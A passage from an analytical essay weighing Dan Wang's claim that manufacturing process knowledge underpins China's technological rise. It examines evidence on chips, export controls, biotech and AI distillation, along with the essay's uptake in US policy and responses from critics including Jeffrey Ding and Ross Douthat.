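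The American lead in biotech looks less secure than Wang thought. In 2019, American regulators approved a drug discovered in China for the first time, and by late 2025 they had approved seven. The investment bank Stifel projected that China would supply 37 percent of the molecules that large drug companies licensed in 2025. Neither figure shows that China has overtaken the United States, but drug companies usually license molecules they consider good. China is weaker in medical equipment. In 2024, its hospitals bought only about a quarter of their imaging machines from domestic suppliers.

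Wang gave no date or market share for his prediction that China would dominate the electrolyzer industry. Blaugher and colleagues don't assess electrolyzers in their review of electrical equipment, which covers nuclear, solar and wind power and transmission. China's record in solar makes the forecast plausible but doesn't show that it came true.

**Chips and chipmaking tools.** Wang put Chinese firms at least five years behind TSMC in logic chips. According to the staff researchers, many analysts now put China at least two years behind the cutting edge. Both figures are minimums, so they don't show that the gap has shrunk by three years. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, surprised many experts by making a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei with older lithography machines. But the process was inefficient and produced too few usable chips to meet domestic demand.

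The gains have been much larger in older types of chip. Chinese firms had 33 percent of world production capacity for basic logic chips in 2023, up from 19 percent in 2015, and SMIC became the world's third-largest contract chipmaker in early 2024. Chipmaking equipment remains a bottleneck. The plan called for Chinese suppliers to have half of the domestic market by 2020, but they had only 16 percent in late 2024. They met less than a tenth of domestic demand in 2023 for the tools used to make more advanced chips, of 14 to 20 nanometres. Wang's judgement that the United States was strong in this field still looks sound.

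### Did the chip controls backfire?

Wang expected American export controls to help Chinese chip suppliers by forcing customers to buy from them. The best evidence that restrictions can help domestic suppliers in this way comes from farming. After Washington restricted dealings with organisations that used forced labour in Xinjiang, the centre of Chinese cotton growing, Chinese cotton-picking machines came to dominate the domestic market. Blaugher and colleagues attribute most of China's recent gains in high-end farm machinery to lack of access to foreign brands.

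A cotton picker is much easier to build than a lithography machine, though. Blaugher and colleagues conclude that the controls "likely further delayed" China's efforts to build an advanced chip industry. They don't estimate how long the delay was, and SMIC still made progress with older machines despite the restrictions on the newest ones. But SMIC would probably have done at least as well with access to better machines.

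Wang also claimed that the controls had "jump-start[ed]" Chinese investment in science and research, but they at most sped up an effort that was already under way. Chinese spending on basic research had grown faster than total research spending in every year but one since 2014. The government's main chip investment drive began in 2014, eight years before the sweeping controls of October 2022. State-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion by 2024, and a new $47.5 billion fund that year may partly reflect the pressure from Washington.

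The controls can delay Chinese chipmakers now and strengthen Chinese toolmakers later, but evidence up to 2025 supports the delay more clearly. For Wang to be right about the longer term, Chinese toolmakers would have to use demand from their captive customers to develop better machines. Their small share of the market for advanced tools suggests that this will take time.

### Artificial intelligence and distillation

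Wang's claim that China was at the forefront of artificial intelligence looks stronger in late 2026 than when he made it. The leading models are still American, but the best Chinese ones are only months behind. Chinese companies also make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

His claim that copying doesn't explain this progress is now in dispute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models.

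The argument is partly about how much distillation matters. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Wang's claim no longer holds for the most recent progress. It could still be true of the period he wrote about, because ChatGPT had been public for only three months when the essay appeared, so Chinese companies had had little time to learn from it.

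Even if distillation turns out to be a minor factor, Wang's explanation doesn't fit language models well. He offers manufacturing skill as the alternative to copying, but language models aren't manufactured, and he never explains how experience in making phones or batteries would help companies build them.

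## Who used the argument, and what do its critics say?

American policy advisers began citing Wang's essay within two months, but there is no clear sign that it changed any law or programme. Many people in Washington had reached similar conclusions from other sources.

### The essay in Washington

The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, held a private workshop on Chinese technology for experts and officials in the winter of 2022–23. Engelke and Weinstein (2023) summarised Wang's essay fairly in the resulting memo, *Assessing China's approach to technological competition with the United States*. They wrote that China had overtaken the United States in many industrial applications because it built its technology on large-scale manufacturing and the know-how that comes with it. Oddly, they presented this as more evidence of the trend shown by figures on science PhDs and leading AI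 papers, although Wang argues that such figures are a poor guide to industrial strength.

Engelke and Weinstein wanted to limit export controls to the most sensitive technologies, keep up trade and scientific exchange with China, strengthen American research and avoid alienating allies. These recommendations have little to do with factories, though the two did welcome the money for workforce training in recent American laws. They also warned that controls imposed by one country alone eventually stop working, which is close to Wang's view.

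In February 2025, David Lin (2025) cited Wang's essay in his prepared statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He was one of ten witnesses at the commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), where Vice Chair Randall Schriver asked whether the United States needed new measures or could rely on its innovation to "run faster than China". Lin worked for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group founded by Eric Schmidt, who had an essay in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* as Wang's.

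Lin cited Wang once, for the claim that putting factories next to research centres helps China test and deploy inventions quickly. This is part of Wang's account of Shenzhen, but Lin doesn't mention workers' skills. The rest of his testimony is closer to Wang's argument. His group had compared the two countries in twelve technologies and put China ahead in four: batteries, 5G, commercial drones and advanced manufacturing. All four depend heavily on factories or infrastructure.

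Lin feared that Americans might invent a working fusion reactor without being able to build many of them, as had happened with solar panels. An American laboratory had made the 2022 fusion breakthrough, but China was spending nearly twice as much on fusion as the US Department of Energy. Lin's remedies included a White House technology council, automated laboratories and regional innovation zones, but he said little about how to rebuild production skills.

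Liza Tobin (2025), a former US official, made a similar case at the same hearing without citing Wang. She argued that whoever controls manufacturing influences how technologies develop and which inventions reach mass production. China's share of world manufacturing output rose from about 9 percent in 2001 to 35 percent in 2020, when the American share was 12 percent. But Tobin explains this rise very differently from Wang, emphasising state power, subsidies and unfair trade, which she calls "brute force economics". She also worries that China could outproduce the United States in a long war. She supports export controls much more strongly than Wang does, though she calls them "a speed bump, not a moat".

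In its report to Congress that November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission came even closer to Wang's thesis. It concluded that "innovation follows manufacturing" and that important innovations often happen on the factory floor. But it credited Gary Pisano and Willy Shih, two Harvard Business School professors, with popularising the underlying idea in 2009. They used the term "industrial commons" for the suppliers, skills and equipment that a country's manufacturers share. The report doesn't cite Wang at all. (This is the same Shih whose view of tools Wang had disputed.)

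Counting citations is therefore a poor way to measure Wang's influence. Engelke and Weinstein cited him but made different recommendations. The commission reached much the same conclusion as Wang without citing him. It may have picked up some of his argument indirectly, but Pisano and Shih's earlier work is enough to explain the similarity.

The commission also gives examples of know-how moving between firms, of which Wang's essay has few. BYD made mobile phone batteries before it made car batteries. Tesla worked with a Chinese company, LK Group, on a machine that casts a car frame in one piece, and LK reportedly later shared the technology with other Chinese carmakers, including Xiaomi.

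However, the commission puts much more weight on coercion. In 2024, 40 percent of surveyed American multinationals that shared technology with Chinese partners said the government had compelled them to. The commission also cites research finding that the joint ventures China long required of foreign carmakers improved the quality of the Chinese partners' own cars by up to 12.7 percent between 2007 and 2014. Wang treats forced transfer and process knowledge as competing explanations, but they are compatible, because local workers still learn by doing when a government forces a foreign company to teach them.

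Some of the commission's advice fits Wang's argument. It asked Congress to renew and expand the powers in the CHIPS Act, create a public body to finance domestic industry, and pay for training in the full range of production skills. It also proposed a government-owned, contractor-run plant that could switch quickly between making different kinds of drones and retrain workers in fast production.

### What happened to the American programmes

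The chip programme has lasted best. According to Tobin, by early 2025 TSMC had begun making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona, and $52 billion in federal funding had attracted nearly $450 billion of private investment. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for new chip plants from 25 to 35 percent. The following month the Trump administration used grants promised to Intel to buy about a tenth of the company.

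The same July law cut back the clean energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act. That September, it ended the tax credit for buying electric cars. It also set early deadlines for wind and solar projects, the first in July 2026. The law kept credits for making batteries and solar parts in America but added limits on Chinese involvement. Factories therefore kept much of their direct support but lost some of the demand that would have given them production experience.

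Immigration enforcement created a different problem for Wang's plan to bring in foreign manufacturers. In September 2025 immigration officers raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia and detained about 475 people, most of them South Korean. Many were there to install equipment and get the plant running, so if process knowledge travels with people, they were the people America needed to learn from.

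An earlier dispute over Ford and the Chinese battery maker CATL shows that Beijing also worries about losing know-how. Ford announced in February 2023 that it would work with CATL on a battery plant in Michigan. As Engelke and Weinstein recount, politicians in Washington protested, while officials in Beijing wanted a review to make sure Ford couldn't acquire CATL's technology.

### Two views from Peking University

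The essay has drawn few direct replies. Most of Wang's critics respond to his later work or to the general idea that manufacturing brings technological leadership. Engelke and Weinstein compare the essay with the views of two Chinese scholars, but both scholars had made their arguments before it appeared.

Wang Jisi, an influential scholar at Peking University, accepted that China was closing the technology gap but thought the United States kept important advantages, including its open education model and its ability to develop talent. His view is compatible with the essay, which concedes that America leads in science. They disagree about how much that lead matters if other countries make the products. Talent could also help with production, since universities train process engineers as well as scientists.

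Yao Yang, an economist at the same university, argued that China had overreacted to American efforts to separate the two countries' technology industries and now put too much emphasis on self-sufficiency. Dan Wang expected American pressure to help Chinese suppliers, but Yao saw the turn inward as harmful. Dan Wang's own account of how those suppliers developed gives Yao some support, because they learned from foreign companies that China may lose by cutting itself off, even if its suppliers gain customers.

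### Jeffrey Ding and the spread of technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the most developed rival account in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and computers, which keep improving and are used in many industries. He argues that the countries that gain most from these technologies are those where they spread most widely through the economy, a process called diffusion, and that inventing them first or dominating the industry that makes them matters less.

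Ding contrasts this with the common view that a country rises by capturing a few new, fast-growing industries. If an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy doubles its productivity with the same workers and capital, national output rises by about 2 percent. A technology that makes every industry 10 percent more productive raises output by about 10 percent, but slowly, because firms have to reorganise their work and train people to use it.

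Training is the core of Ding's explanation. Countries spread a new technology quickly when their schools, universities and professional bodies produce many competent engineers, and a small scientific elite can't do this alone. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States had a broad base of mechanical engineers who helped spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and it became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it was slower to spread computing through the rest of its economy.

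Ding expects AI to be a technology of this kind and finds China weaker at adopting technology than at inventing it. Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software, and far fewer universities in China than in the United States meet a basic standard in AI research. He thinks assessments based on research strength, such as a report by Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, exaggerate the Chinese challenge.

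Ding and Wang agree that people overrate invention, and both explain success by the skills of a large workforce, but they disagree about what counts as success. Wang's best examples are the solar panel, battery and drone industries. Ding's theory implies that a country can dominate several such industries without becoming the leading economic power, as Japan did not in the 1980s despite having plenty of process knowledge.

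China's recent record gives Ding some support. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a "two-speed economy", in which favoured high-tech industries grow fast but are too small to make up for weakness elsewhere. Wang had predicted in his *2022 letter* that technological success wouldn't prevent a slowdown, so he and Ding disagree less about growth than their theories suggest.

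Industrial robots are a harder case for Ding. The number of robots per 10,000 workers in Chinese industry rose from 19 in 2015 to 470 in 2023, the third-highest in the world. But about two-thirds of the robots installed in 2023 went to electronics, cars, and metal and machinery. China clearly spreads technology well within its strongest manufacturing industries, while Ding's doubts are about the whole economy, including services and small firms.

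Ding's argument is also less relevant to war. Economy-wide productivity helps a country pay for a military over decades, but in a long conflict it also matters who can make drones and munitions next month. Tobin's worry about wartime production could be justified even if Ding is right about growth. Ding's theory also rests on a handful of historical cases, which is probably unavoidable with industrial revolutions but makes it harder to rule out other explanations.

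By 2025 there was more evidence on Chinese AI, though much of it didn't settle Ding's question. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that January, at a lower computing cost, according to Lin. He noted that it came from a small, moderately funded group of engineers without direct government ties. That was a success in innovation, where Ding already rated China more highly than in adoption. In August the Chinese government announced an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry and public services, but the announcement doesn't show how widely AI was adopted.

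The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) suggests how Wang's and Ding's ideas might fit together. Chinese companies release many models openly, so factories, warehouses and robot makers can use them cheaply. This use produces specialised data, which the paper says may improve the next models and give China advantages that American firms can't easily match, even if those firms keep the best models. If this works, the large manufacturing base Wang describes would help AI spread, which would answer Ding's doubts. But factory data would help more with robots and production lines than with office work.

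### How Wang changed the argument

Wang returned to the subject in "The Real China Model" (*Foreign Affairs*, September/October 2025), written with Arthur Kroeber, founder of the research firm where Wang used to work. They attribute China's strength to what they call "deep infrastructure", which includes transport, digital networks, abundant electricity and a huge industrial workforce with process knowledge. They treat skill as one foundation among several, whereas in 2023 Wang presented manufacturing as the main one.

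This version is easier to test, since anyone can compare power stations and railways. It also gives the state more credit, because Chinese governments and state-owned companies built most of that infrastructure. And it is more relevant to AI, because data centres need a lot of electricity and China can add generating capacity quickly.

Wang's book *Breakneck* (2025) moves further from manufacturing. It contrasts China, an "engineering state" that builds at great speed, with America, a "lawyerly society" that is good at stopping things. The book still discusses process knowledge, but much of it is about how the two countries are governed, including the harm Chinese leaders did by treating people as an engineering problem in the one-child policy and the Covid lockdowns. *How China Builds* (Sisson, 2026) explains that Wang hopes each country will adopt some of the other's strengths and thinks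 America is more likely to do so.

Wang's warning to Americans remained much the same. In August 2025, Barron's reported in *Brace for a Second China Shock. Advanced Manufacturing Is at Risk* that he feared competition from China would again cause job losses, this time in advanced manufacturing, unless policymakers changed their approach.

Wang became more interested in Silicon Valley's claims about AI. In his annual letter of January 2026, he was sceptical that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, how well each country uses AI will matter a great deal, and he and Ding have similar reasons to look beyond laboratory research.

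### Objections to the later work

A published reply to "The Real China Model" objects that China's process knowledge "wasn't free". It argues that Wang and Kroeber overlook the authoritarian system behind it, which denied migrant workers equal citizenship and took much of the value they created. America therefore couldn't copy the results just by thinking as Beijing does. This is a serious objection to presenting China as a model, but a weaker one to the idea of process knowledge, because Germany and Japan also developed great manufacturing skill, and Wang's original model was Germany.

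Several reviewers of *Breakneck* object to its contrast between engineers and lawyers. Hu (2025), in *How China Engineered the Next Century*, considers it too simple, and Sisson thinks the book instead shows how little control any government has over a large, complex society. Neither criticism weakens the 2023 essay much, because Wang argues there that companies do most of the learning and that officials often waste money. But Sisson's point is a reason to doubt that governments can create process knowledge by decree. Farrell's skepticism about building projects leads to a similar conclusion.

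The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat challenged the argument more directly in a September 2025 interview with Wang, *China's Quest to Engineer the Future*, where he was sceptical that China would dominate the century (Douthat, 2025). The Lowy Institute's *China vs America* highlights several doubts from the interview, including that China may only have been catching up and will run out of things to imitate. If so, process knowledge would be very useful to a country making products that others had designed, but much less useful once it had to design new ones.

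The objection no longer fits batteries and consumer drones, where Chinese firms have nobody ahead of them to imitate, but it may still apply to advanced chips and airliners. Some work falls in between, with a Chinese supplier helping to invent a process for a product designed in the United States. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes how Apple and a Chinese supplier, Lens Technology, developed a new way to cut glass with lasers for phone and tablet screens. The method became an industry standard.

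According to the Lowy Institute, Douthat's decisive argument was that America still attracts migrants, both students seeking high-tech jobs and the thousands who cross the Darién Gap, the jungle between Colombia and Panama, to reach the United States. This answers Wang better than it may seem to. If know-how resides in people, a country that skilled people want to move to can acquire it by admitting them instead of spending decades building it up.
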